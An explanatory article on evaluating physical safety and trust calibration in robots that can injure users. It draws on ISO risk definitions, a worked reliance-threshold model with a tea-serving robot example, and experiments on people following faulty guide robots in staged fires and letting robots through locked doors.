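# Safety and trust calibration as evaluation standards for robots that can injure their users

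## Robots that can hurt people, and what it means to trust one

Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study of how people and robots work, move and communicate together. Some of these robots can injure their users. A robot that lifts a patient out of bed can drop her, and a car that steers itself can hit a barrier while the driver looks at a phone. Researchers and standards bodies therefore evaluate such robots on two properties. Physical safety is whether the robot keeps the risk of injury within limits, and trust calibration is how well people's trust in the robot matches what it can do. Many robots must meet safety requirements before they can be sold, while trust calibration is so far mostly a criterion that researchers use.

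### Which robots, and who is near them

The machines range from factory equipment to household goods. A collaborative factory arm shares a workspace with people instead of standing behind a fence. Home and care robots fetch things, help people out of chairs or carry them. Surgical robots and exoskeletons (powered frames that a person wears) work on or around the body. Guide robots lead people through buildings, and a partly automated car does some of the driving while a person stays responsible for the rest. Humanoids are the newest of these machines. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, name Tesla, Figure, Sunday Robotics and 1X among the companies building robots for human surroundings, and point out that more than 50 million Roomba vacuum cleaners have already worked in homes. A Roomba can do little worse than trip someone,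 but a machine strong enough to lift a full laundry basket can do more harm.

No single safety standard covers all robots that can hurt people. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has one standard, ISO 10218, for industrial robots and another for robots that serve people outside the factory. *Robots and robotic devices* (2014) focuses on three types of personal care robot: the mobile servant, the physical assistant and the person carrier. A draft successor, *Robotics*, went out to vote in August 2024. It also covers delivery and cleaning robots in public places and has a chapter on wearable robots, but it excludes industrial and medical robots.

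The people at risk also differ in how much they know about the danger. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the general standard for machine design, tells designers to consider operators, maintenance staff, apprentices, the general public and anyone else who might foreseeably come near. Someone who operates a nearby machine probably knows the hazard. An office worker may not, but knows the site's rules. Visitors and children are likely to know very little about either. Factories can mostly keep such people out, but homes and hospital wards are full of them, and the robot's own user is often among them.

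Researchers studied people's trust in autopilots and control systems long before robots came into the home, but robots differ from those systems. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, 2021) lists mobility as the first difference, since a moving robot can injure the person working next to it. A robot can also go out of control at a distance, and its shape may be unfamiliar to the people around it.

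### Harm and risk

Suppose a robot makes tea for an elderly woman who lives alone. It carries the cup across the kitchen, holds it out to her, and lets go when its sensors register that she has taken the weight.

In machine safety, harm means "physical injury or damage to health", such as a scalded hand. This excludes property damage such as a ruined carpet, although Electropedia's *harm* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, also includes damage to property and the environment. Risk combines the severity of a possible harm with its probability. ISO is still revising its general standard, and a further draft, *Safety of machinery* (2026), was open for comment until September 2026, but the definition of risk is old and stable, and Electropedia's *risk* (2013) has the same wording.

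ISO divides the probability of harm into people's exposure to the hazard, the likelihood of the hazardous event, and a person's ability to avoid or limit the harm. With the tea, severity depends on how hot the drink is and how much of it lands on her. Exposure depends on how many cups she takes in a day and how long she sits within reach of the arm. The hazardous event might be a gripper that opens half a second early. Whether she then escapes the scald depends on her reflexes, whether she has room to pull back, and whether she knew that the robot sometimes lets go too soon. ISO lists awareness of risk among the factors a designer can consider, alongside agility and experience of the machine. The user's beliefs about the robot are therefore already part of the risk.

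Engineering can't remove all of the risk. The risk that remains after protective measures is called residual risk. ISO calls a risk tolerable when people accept that level of risk in a given context, based on the current values of society and, at a minimum, the law. People can disagree about what that level should be. The maker of the tea robot could bring the risk close to zero by serving every drink lukewarm in a lidded cup, but then the woman might well go back to making her own. Pagliarani and colleagues describe this trade-off more generally, noting that a robot that halts or withdraws whenever a person comes near may do so too often to work with anyone. They add that acceptable limits depend on the person near the robot. A robot that works near the head of a premature infant needs evidence specific to that infant's vulnerability, and a person with a frail hand that is slow to pull away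 is a milder case of the same problem.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The woman cannot inspect the software that controls the robot's grip. Schoeller, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Trust as Extended Control*, treat this as normal for anyone who works with a robot, since its internal workings are hidden and the user has to infer them from what it does. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, argue that trust guides people's decisions to rely on a machine when they cannot fully understand it.

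Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". This requires a goal (here, a cup of tea), an uncertain outcome, and something for the person to lose. If the robot handed the woman a paper napkin, she would have expectations of the robot but hardly any need for trust.

*What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) finds no consensus in HRI on how to define trust. It gives Lee and See's definition alongside one that equates trust with reliance on influential others not to act against one's wellbeing. In 1995, the organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which Lee and See acknowledged was the most widely used definition at the time. These definitions differ over where trust sits in a chain that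 Lee and See borrowed from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman treat trust as an intention, and some writers treat it as a behaviour. Lee and See treat it as an attitude because too many other things affect behaviour, such as people's workload and their confidence in their own skill. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) still uses Lee and See's definition word for word.

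Reliance is what the person does. The woman relies on the robot when she takes the cup, when she looks away while the arm is moving, and when she doesn't press the stop button. A grandson who plays on the floor under the arm also relies on it, though he may never have formed an opinion of it.

People may rely on a robot more or less than they trust it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and mean to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that doing so is more trouble than it's worth. Similarly, the woman may trust her robot completely and still pour her own tea, because the robot takes four minutes to cross the kitchen. A month later, she has seen the robot spill and thinks it quite likely to spill again. But her wrist is in plaster and nobody else is in the house, so she takes the cup from the robot rather than lift a full kettle with one hand. An observer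 who only counted the cups she took from it would wrongly conclude that she did not trust the robot at first and trusts it now. Questionnaires can mislead too. According to Rezaei Khavas, people report more trust in a robot when the situation is imaginary than they act on when the risk is real.

A robot's trustworthiness is how far it deserves reliance in a given task and setting. According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), philosophers and psychologists agree that trust is an attitude one party has towards another, that trustworthiness is a property of that other party, and that both can vary from one task to the next. The tea robot may deserve reliance with a half-full mug on a flat floor but not with a full one on a thick rug. Trust can also rise while trustworthiness stays the same. Pagliarani and colleagues note that an approachable appearance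 shapes what people expect of a robot before it has done anything.

Pagliarani and colleagues require a trustworthy robot to fail rarely and to behave in ways people can anticipate. One of their examples is an assistive arm that gives no sign of whether it will hand over a cup or set it down. A woman reaches out, the arm moves down towards the table, her fingers catch the rim, and tea spills over her wrist, although every component worked as designed. Requiring predictability seems fair, but it makes trustworthiness depend partly on the people who watch the robot, and so a little harder to distinguish from trust.

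### Too much trust and too little

Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the robot can do. The user underestimates the chance of failure, the loss it would cause, or both. If the woman has taken two hundred cups without a spill and now takes them without looking up from the television, she may have misjudged the chance. If she thinks a spill would only wet her sleeve, she has misjudged the loss. Undertrust is trust that falls short of what the robot can do. The user refuses useful help or ignores a correct warning.

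These ideas took shape in research on automation, and the older terms describe behaviour. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used "misuse" to mean over-relying on an automatic system, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. They used "disuse" for neglecting or underusing the system, and "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a job without regard to how this affects the people left running it. Safety engineers define misuse differently. ISO's term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" means a use that the designer did not intend but that readily predictable human behaviour can bring about. A person can over-rely on a robot even while using it for the task its maker intended.

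Parasuraman and Riley blamed much disuse on false alarms, and many of the false alarms on designers who forget how rare the dangerous condition is. In an invented example, one in a hundred of the tea robot's cups is dangerously hot, and a sensor catches every such cup but also wrongly flags five per cent of the safe ones. Over a hundred cups, this seemingly good sensor gives about six warnings, five of them false. A sensible person soon starts ignoring the warnings and misses the true one.

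Both failures occur in practice. In a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) reported that operators often underuse automated aids and often rely on them too much. As an example of overreliance, Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. As an example of underuse, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

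Lee and See linked these behaviours to trust. They drew a graph of the user's trust against the automation's capability, with a diagonal line where the two match and trust is calibrated. Points above the line represent overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and points below it represent undertrust (they call it distrust), which may lead to disuse. They also asked how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability (resolution) and whether it applies to the right function at the right moment (specificity). The graph is easier to understand than to use, because it assumes that trust and capability share a scale, when in practice trust is often measured with a questionnaire and capability on a test bench.

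More trust is an improvement only below the line on the graph. Sanneman and Shah (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, argue that the goal should be to align trust with the system's true capabilities. They are responding to other roboticists, who had given increased trust as a reason for building robots that explain themselves. They imagine a factory arm that can lift parts of up to ten kilograms but cannot sense whether someone is in its workspace. A worker would be right to trust the arm to lift those parts, but would be in danger if he trusted it to stop for him. They also imagine a partly automated car that has learned mostly from motorway driving and does worse on city streets. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, want trust to align with the robot's skills throughout HRI, and they count overtrust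 as a safety risk.

Schoeller and colleagues more or less treat overtrust as a threat to safety and undertrust as only a loss of money. That may be about right on a production line, but it fits the tea robot badly, because a woman who won't let the robot carry the cup will carry the kettle herself and may be scalded. Lee and See were more careful, and wrote that misuse and disuse can each compromise safety as well as profit.

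### The two questions

Anyone evaluating such a robot therefore has to ask whether it is safe enough and whether its users know how far they can rely on it. How safe the woman feels near the arm, which researchers call perceived safety, does not answer either question.

A robot's safety and the calibration of its user's trust are separate questions, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the other. If a tea-serving robot spills one cup in five and its user knows it, her trust is well calibrated, but the tea will probably scald her within the week. If it spills one cup in ten thousand and she believes it never spills, she overtrusts it slightly but is much safer. Calibration matters little for a robot that serves lukewarm tea in a lidded cup. It starts to matter when the remaining risk of injury is significant and the user can reduce it, for example by keeping her hand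 clear or looking up at the right moment. The driver of a partly automated car is in that position for much of the journey.

Pagliarani and colleagues argue that anyone who calls a robot trustworthy should provide evidence that its physical risk is bounded and that people's expectations match its demonstrated abilities and limits. They offer this as a research agenda with candidate criteria. For physical risk, designers can already use ISO's definitions and procedures.

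## How misplaced trust turns into injury

A user's trust does not make a robot's gripper open too early. It affects where her hand is when the gripper opens, and whether she is looking. The argument that overtrust leads to injury starts from there, and it has five premises:

1. The robot sometimes fails.
2. A failure can release harmful energy, such as heat or force, or lead a person into danger.
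3. The person's attention, distance from the robot or own judgement is a barrier between the failure and an injury.
4. The person's trust decides whether that barrier stays up.
5. The injury may come too fast for the person to correct her mistake, and nobody can undo it afterwards.

For the woman with the tea robot, the barrier is glancing at the gripper and keeping her hand out of the way. For a pedestrian near an automated car, it is mostly distance. For someone following a guide robot out of a burning building, it is her own sense of where the exits are. If all five premises hold, a person who trusts the robot too much gives up a protection she still needs.

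Speed and permanence matter because people usually learn how far to trust a machine from its mistakes. Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues call this recalibration in *Overtrusting robots*, and write that overtrusting users either don't notice the errors or don't adjust to them. If a robot rarely fails, there may be no errors to notice. If it spills one cup in 200 at random, about 37 per cent of its users will see no spill in their first 200 cups, and some of them will first discover the problem when they are scalded. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that hardware can also wear while uneventful use builds the user's confidence. They consider the user who overtrusts after many routine handovers the most important case.

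### Errors about the chance and errors about the loss

In 2018, Wagner, Borenstein and Howard defined overtrust as misjudging either the chance that a robot will fail or the loss that would result. Each error concerns one term in a standard formula for risk. In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) multiply the probability of each action the robot might take by the loss it would cause, then add the results. The person compares this total with the risk she is willing to take. Lee and See had called trust an attitude, but Wagner, Robinette and Howard treat it as a belief that the robot will act to reduce the person's risk, because they want a robot to be able to use trust in calculations. *A theoretical conceptualization for overtrust* (2017) had already used a risk equation to separate overtrust into factors.

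Wagner and colleagues asked parents of children with mobility impairments about rehabilitation exoskeletons, and the answers show where both errors could arise. Most of the parents expected their children to run, jump or climb in the device, and 62 per cent said they would typically or completely trust their child to handle risky situations. The children's average age was under nine. A parent who doesn't realise that the exoskeleton could topple on a climbing frame has misjudged the chance of failure. A parent who knows it could topple but expects a bruise, when the likely result is a broken leg, has misjudged the loss. Better reliability figures would help only the first parent. The survey recorded what parents expected, not what their children went on to do.

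Researchers still disagree about what counts as too much trust. Aroyo and colleagues describe a 2020 workshop where participants from law, philosophy, robotics and other fields struggled to agree on necessary and sufficient conditions for overtrust. One participant found it strange to put trust on a scale that continues past the optimal level. That level can be calculated, at least for a single decision.

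### The reliance threshold

Suppose the user loses C each time she checks on the robot, and checking always catches a failure. The robot fails with probability p, and if it fails when she hasn't checked, she loses L.

- If she checks, she pays C.
- If she relies on the robot, she loses p × L on average.

Relying is sensible when p × L is less than C, or equivalently when p is less than C/L, and checking is sensible when p is above that threshold.

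Suppose the woman is willing to look up from the television at most 1,000 times to avoid one scald, so C/L is one in 1,000. Her robot spills one cup in 200, so she should watch it. If she believes it spills one cup in 20, she undertrusts it, and if she believes it spills one in 500, she overtrusts it, but she watches it in both cases. If she believes it spills one in 5,000, she stops watching. A wrong belief about the robot changes her decision only when C/L lies between the spill rate she believes and the true one.

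A mistake about the loss instead moves the threshold. If the woman thinks a spill would only wet her sleeve, and so counts it as a tenth as bad as it is, her threshold rises to one in 100. She will then stop watching a robot that she correctly believes spills one cup in 200.

The threshold also makes sense of Wagner and colleagues' example of the trust fall, in which one person leans backwards and relies on another to catch her. Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, give the person who leans 12 points if her partner catches her, none if he doesn't, and 6 if she stays upright. Compared with being caught, she gets 6 fewer points if she stays upright and 12 fewer if he misses her, so C/L is a half. She should lean back if she thinks her partner is more likely than not to catch her. Wagner and colleagues say only that this probability must be sufficiently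 high.

The calculation makes two assumptions that are often false. The first is that checking catches every failure. If checking prevents only a fraction e of the injuries that would otherwise happen, the threshold becomes C/(e × L), so when watching prevents fewer injuries, a user may as well look away from a less reliable robot. The second assumption is that the person who checks is the one who would get hurt. A driver makes the effort of watching the road, but a pedestrian may be the one injured, so a driver who considers only the danger to himself will stop watching too soon.

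### Scalds per thousand cups

In an example with invented figures, a robot spills 5 of every 1,000 hot drinks it delivers. A watchful user pulls back in time to avoid 80 per cent of the scalds, and an inattentive user avoids 10 per cent.

| Robot | User | Spills per 1,000 deliveries | Scalds per 1,000 deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spills 1 in 200 | Watchful | 5 | 1.0 |
| Spills 1 in 200 | Inattentive | 5 | 4.5 |
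| Spills 1 in 800 | Watchful | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Spills 1 in 800 | Inattentive | 1.25 | about 1.1 |

With the same robot, the inattentive user suffers four and a half times as many scalds as the watchful one. If the maker makes the robot four times as reliable and the watchful user stops watching it in response, she suffers slightly more scalds than before.

But she may not be making a mistake. In this example, watching prevents a scald in 70 per cent of spills (80 per cent minus 10). If she is still willing to glance up 1,000 times to avoid one scald, watching is worthwhile to her only if the robot spills more than about one cup in 700. The better robot spills one in 800, so a user who knows exactly how reliable it is can sensibly stop watching. Her trust is well calibrated, and she gets scalded about as often as before, but she no longer has to keep looking up. Good calibration gives her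 the best balance of trouble and injury by her own standards. That balance may not minimise injuries, so a hospital that counted only scalds would prefer her to keep watching.

The 80 per cent is also generous for some users. A hospital patient who reacts slowly might avert few scalds however closely she watched.

### Where the argument lapses

If the cup has a secure lid, the argument fails at the second premise, whatever the woman believes about the gripper. This is a large part of the case for relying on design instead of trust calibration.

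The argument also fails if the user could not have intervened. If a robot's arm gives way while it is carrying a patient from her bed to a chair, it makes no difference whether she was watching. How much she trusted the robot may have mattered when she agreed to let it lift her, but it no longer affects her safety once she is in the air.

Wagner and colleagues build both exceptions into their account of trust. They hold that a situation calls for trust only if the person risks something by trusting and could have chosen not to. They tested this on 128 people recruited online, who read short stories about investing money, finding a way out and hiring someone, and judged whether the choice in each story indicated trust. Participants agreed with the researchers 93 per cent of the time about stories that met the conditions, but only 66 per cent about stories that didn't. Some of the disagreement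 concerned stories in which one character's fate depended entirely on the other, so many people would apparently say that the patient in the robot's arms trusts it. That may be a correct use of the word, but her trust has no effect on whether she falls.

The third premise is harder to satisfy than it looks because of timing. Inagaki and Itoh (2013) included the time available for human intervention in their framework for analysing drivers' overreliance on driver assistance systems. The argument requires a failure that is slow enough for a ready person to respond but too fast for an unready person to catch up. A tipping cup fits, and so might a car that drifts slowly out of its lane. A robot arm that swings into someone's head within a few hundredths of a second does not, because even an attentive person would have no time to duck and would have had to keep her distance beforehand.

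### Does trust decide whether people stay on guard?

The premise most open to doubt is that trust determines whether the barrier stays in place, though some experiments support it. In *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*, Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues (2019) had 30 people, nearly all students, walk on a treadmill and carry balls across a virtual street with automated cars. The cars drove defensively, normally or aggressively, at crossings with and without traffic lights, and participants rated their trust after each of the six combinations. Higher trust was associated with crossing closer to the cars and with more jaywalking. Participants who trusted the normal and aggressive cars more also looked at them less while crossing, although these correlations were modest (−0.34 and −0.25).

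Other results from the same experiment fit less well. People with more trust waited longer before crossing, although the researchers had expected them to wait less, and trust had no clear relation to walking speed. The traffic lights may explain some of this, since they raised people's trust and also gave them a reason to wait. The cars also always stopped for anyone on the road, so stepping out in front of one wasn't dangerous even in the simulation. The experiment supports the claim that people lower their guard when they trust a vehicle, but it can't show how often that leads to injury.

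Drivers may do something similar around other people's cars. In *Trusting Other Vehicles' Automatic Emergency Braking Decreases Self-Protective Driving*, Kinosada, Kobayashi and Shinohara (2020) studied people driving close to vehicles with assistance systems and concluded that drivers protect themselves less when they trust those vehicles to brake automatically. If they are right, a person can overtrust a machine that she doesn't own and has never used.

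*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both people's trust in automation and how much they depended on it. The average correlation across people was quite low, so people who trusted the automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. A given person might still look away more often as her own trust grows, even if nervous and relaxed users differ in how often they look away to begin with. But an evaluator can't tell from a trust questionnaire which of two users will be watching when the robot fails. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* describes empirical findings on trust and attention as scarce.

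People may also trust a machine and keep watching it. In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, a survey of people who drive such cars, respondents reported high trust and said they monitored the car's performance most of the time. Only 1 per cent said they rarely monitored the road, and 1 per cent said they slept in the car while it was partly driving itself. These figures are self-reported, and not everyone would admit to sleeping at the wheel. Even if they are accurate, 1 per cent will amount to many inattentive drivers once the cars are common.

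People can also stop watching for reasons other than a mistaken belief. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 40 people steered and managed fuel by hand in a flight simulation over four half-hour sessions, while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions and missed some of them. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, either high or low, and alternated every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant-reliability groups were substantially worse than the others at detecting the routine's failures. Some of them had a routine with constantly low reliability, so believing that the automation was excellent seems unlikely to fully explain the result.

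Aroyo and colleagues distinguish complacency, a loss of vigilance, from overtrust, in which a person actively assumes the system can do more than it can. The woman might know that her robot spills one cup in 200 and still stop watching it during the evening news. Telling her the spill rate again would not help much. Inagaki and Itoh similarly distinguish overtrust, which concerns how a driver judges the situation, from overreliance, which concerns what the driver then does. In their framework, overreliance depends partly on the benefits the driver expects, so two drivers with the same view of a car's abilities may act differently if one of them badly wants to answer a message.

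People sometimes rely on a robot they distrust because they think they have nothing better. Wagner and colleagues ran online experiments in which people had to escape a virtual maze and could ask a robot to guide them. Some could earn a bonus of up to a dollar for getting out quickly. After the robot had guided them badly, people tended to report less trust in it, yet many chose it again for a second maze, and their comments suggested that they considered a bad guide better than none. The share who chose to follow it dropped by 30 per cent. When the researchers presented the same task as an emergency in which the participant's character might die, the drop was 50 per cent. The larger loss made people more careful, as the risk formula predicts, even though the loss was imaginary. In a staged evacuation with artificial smoke, however, most people followed a robot that had already made a mistake.

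These findings support a weaker premise, that trust is one of several things that affect whether the user keeps paying attention. Overtrust is still worth monitoring, because a robot that encourages too much trust makes inattention more likely. The scald calculation doesn't change either, since it depends on how many scalds the user averts, not on why she looked away. But correcting people's beliefs can prevent only some of the injuries that inattention causes.

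### When too little trust injures

A woman who refuses the robot may scald herself with the kettle, and undertrust can do worse harm elsewhere. In a burning building, a visitor might ignore a guide robot that correctly directs people to a side exit, and go back to the main door instead. According to Wagner's slides, people in an evacuation tend to leave by the door they came in through, and casualties can be high where the crowd gets stuck. His example is the Station nightclub fire of 2003, in which 100 people died. No robot was involved in that fire, but it shows how dangerous it can be to head for the familiar door.

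Pagliarani and colleagues say that the two errors "are not symmetric" because people who overestimate a robot may come into contact with it unexpectedly, while people who underestimate it leave useful capabilities unused. The threshold calculation seems to support this. A user who checks a good robot wastes at most C each time, the effort of a glance, while a user who trusts a bad one can lose almost all of L.

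That result depends on the alternative to relying being safe. C was the inconvenience of looking up from the television, which injures nobody. In the burning building, the alternative is another exit that may be blocked. Suppose that only one of two exits is safe, that the robot points to one of them, and that the visitor has no other information and will take the other exit if she ignores the robot. Following a wrong instruction is then as bad as ignoring a correct one, so she should follow the robot as long as it is right more than half the time. A robot that errs one time in ten would be worth following out of the fire, even though a user should still look before taking hot tea from it.

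The tea example gives a similar result once it includes the risk of using the kettle. Suppose, again for illustration, that the woman scalds herself 3 times for every 1,000 cups she makes on her own. With the robot that spills one cup in 200, watchful use leads to 1 scald per 1,000 cups. Refusing that robot therefore leads to 2 more scalds than watchful use, and using it inattentively leads to 3.5 more. Overtrust is the worse error here, as Pagliarani and colleagues would expect. But with the robot that spills one cup in 800, refusal leads to 2.75 more scalds than watchful use, and inattentive use leads to less than one more. Undertrust therefore becomes the more dangerous error as the robot improves, if the risk from the kettle stays the same.

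Undertrust may also last longer. Pagliarani and colleagues describe it as self-reinforcing, because people who expect little of a robot avoid it and so never find out what it can do. Someone who overtrusts a robot will probably learn its limits eventually, perhaps by getting hurt. Injuries from undertrust are also harder to count, because a hospital treating a woman who scalded herself with a kettle has no reason to record that she owned a robot that could have made the tea.

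## Experiments on whether people follow unreliable robots

In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech reported that people in a staged fire followed a robot towards an unfamiliar exit, even when it had got lost minutes earlier. Researchers still cite the experiment as evidence of overtrust, but the figures cited for it differ, and one combines several quite different tests.

### A staged fire

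*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) describes an experiment in which each participant followed a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side to a conference room. The participant then closed the door, filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Nobody had told the participants to expect an emergency. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), most of the volunteers were college students, and a hidden researcher controlled the robot.

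The main experiment had 26 participants. According to slides by Wagner, one of the researchers, the robot led 13 of them to the room efficiently and 13 by a roundabout route. On the roundabout route, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. When the participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which now had bright red lights and was pointing its arms towards an exit at the back of the building. They could also leave by the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs. All 26 followed the robot, although the researchers had expected those who had seen it get lost to ignore it.

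The robot's earlier mistake was fairly mild. It wasted people's time but then brought them to the right place, so they might have concluded that it was slow rather than unsafe to follow in a fire. During the alarm it pointed to a real exit, and the smoke was in the hallway that led back to the entrance, so someone with no opinion of the robot might have gone the same way to avoid the smoke. Also, only 13 people had seen the mistake. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, everyone in a group of 13 would follow it about one time in 18.

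The researchers then tested worse robots on another 16 people. Wagner's slides list five people with an immobilised robot and six with a robot that gave incorrect guidance, which leaves five for a third condition, the broken robot. For several participants, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. Some of them followed it in the emergency anyway. In the incorrect guidance condition, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit and furniture in the way, and most participants still didn't go back the way they had come.

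Robinette said in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) that 37 of the 42 people followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions, and three left through the marked exit. Everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, so the five who didn't must have been among the 16 people in the smaller groups. The other 11 of those 16, or 69 per cent, followed it. That is probably the best figure for how people responded to a plainly malfunctioning robot, although it pools three conditions with five or six people in each.

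Wagner, Borenstein and Howard wrote in a Communications of the ACM column that 95 per cent of participants either followed the robot or stood by it. Robinette counted 39 of 42, or 93 per cent, so the two counts seem to differ by one person. Both percentages combine people who saw a competent robot with people who saw a broken one, and people who followed the robot with people who only stood by it.

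In the same column, they report that most participants explained their choice by saying that the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody would or could have programmed it to lead people astray. These beliefs about the robot fit the definition of overtrust. However, Wagner also notes in his slides that participants focused on the robot and that few noticed the exit sign. Some may never have compared the two exits, in which case their mistake was partly due to inattention.

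### Why people abandoned the robot on a screen

The result surprised the researchers because people in their earlier simulations had abandoned faulty robots. In *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, an early study, Robinette and Howard put 15 volunteers through seven scenarios each in a simulated building. The group later wrote that participants in its pilot studies generally accepted a robot's guidance but quickly rejected it after an unexpected action.

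The online maze experiments had similar results. Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015), in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, found that 53 per cent of people reported less trust in the robot after it guided them poorly. The figure was 50 per cent when the researchers presented the maze as an emergency. People who said they trusted the robot also tended to choose to use it, with a correlation of 0.745.

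A virtual version of the office evacuation gives a fairer comparison than a maze, which differs from an office in many ways. In the virtual study, 114 people with an average age of about 32 followed a robot to a meeting room by either an efficient or a roundabout route, then chose an exit in a simulated emergency. According to Georgia Tech's summary of the simulation research, people did not trust a robot that had previously made mistakes. They probably didn't misread its gestures, because Wagner's group had already tested how well people understood guidance from virtual, remote and physical robots and found consistent results.

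The researchers suggest that the robot in the real hallway became an "authority figure" whom people were more likely to trust under time pressure. Wagner also concludes that virtual tests may miss the visceral side of trusting a robot. Both explanations are plausible, but participants in the staged fire may also have felt more obliged to cooperate than someone doing a simulation at home, because they came from Georgia Tech and were in a building with the people who ran the study.

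Wagner's group also used the virtual office to test whether a robot could regain people's trust after a mistake. The robot apologised for taking so long, promised to be a better guide next time, or said that it had fixed its camera. These statements worked when the robot made them as people were choosing an exit, but not straight after the mistake. The robot had not become more reliable. If a well-timed statement can restore people's willingness to follow, then their tendency to abandon the robot in the simulations was not a very dependable protection either.

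### Later evacuations

A team that included Wagner later staged evacuations with 112 people who didn't know that an alarm would sound (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023, *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*). Robots offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and 95.28 per cent followed. That percentage fits 101 out of 106 people but no whole number out of 112, so the researchers may have left a few people out of the calculation.

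The team tested people alone and in groups, and compared two ways of guiding them to the exit. In one, a single robot leads people all the way. In the other, several robots stay in place and each points people to the next. People got out faster with several robots, but took just as long to start moving.

This larger study supports the finding that people will follow a robot away from the door they know. It is weaker evidence that people follow unreliable robots, because Nayyar and colleagues describe no earlier mistakes by the robots. People who follow a robot that has given them no reason to doubt it are not necessarily overtrusting it. The larger study is also not an independent replication of the first, because Wagner worked on both.

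People may also behave differently if they can see a crowd heading the other way. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a simulation in which the robot pointed to one exit while groups of people ran towards another, and most participants followed the crowd. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in a simulation with a similar conflict, people were more likely to follow the robot if it explained itself. The near-total compliance in the staged fires may therefore depend on the robot being the only guide in sight. In a crowded building, people ignoring a correct robot might be a larger problem than people following a faulty one.

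### Odd requests and a locked door

Other researchers tested whether people do what a robot asks when the request is strange or the robot's purpose is unclear. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Maha Salem and colleagues had a home companion robot ask people for unusual favours, such as throwing away private letters or pouring orange juice into a flower pot. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) reports that participants were significantly less likely to carry out tasks they could not undo. This suggests that people consider the possible loss even when they are inclined to cooperate. But the loss here was a plant or a letter, and people might accept that risk from a robot they would never allow to lift them.

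Booth and colleagues then ran their own experiment at two Harvard dormitories in March 2016. They put a small wheeled robot, driven by a hidden operator, beside a locked door. As people approached, it asked them to let it in or, in some trials, to let it out. Signs at the doors told residents not to admit strangers, and less than a week earlier the students had received an email about thieves who got in by following residents. In some trials, the robot carried a box of cookies and the branding of an invented delivery company, Robot Grub.

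| What the robot asked | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asks to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot asks to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Robot with cookies asks to enter | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

The cookies made a large difference to people who met the robot alone. Many who met the plain robot said they couldn't tell what it was for, while almost everyone who met the delivery robot thought it was delivering cookies. Booth and colleagues compare this with the staged fire, where several participants said they had followed the robot because of the illuminated sign on its side. The cookies and the sign were easy for the researchers to add and proved nothing about the robot.

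Groups let the plain robot in far more often than individuals did. The researchers suggest that people felt reassured by having others present, or kept their doubts to themselves. This is worrying for the use of robots in hospitals and public buildings, where several people may each assume that someone else has checked.

In 15 of the 72 trials, participants mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. Participants helped the robot in 29 of the other 57 trials. Booth and colleagues say the participants who mentioned a bomb did not appear to be joking, and suggest that they may have expected someone else at the university to deal with the threat.

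However, the apparent link between suspecting a bomb and opening the door was not statistically significant, and the interview questions may have contributed to it. The researchers asked people who had helped the robot what concerns or hesitations they had, but asked people who had refused why they didn't let it through. The first question invites people to list dangers, including ones they thought of only afterwards. People who refused could answer the second without mentioning any danger, for example by saying they didn't know what the robot was doing there.

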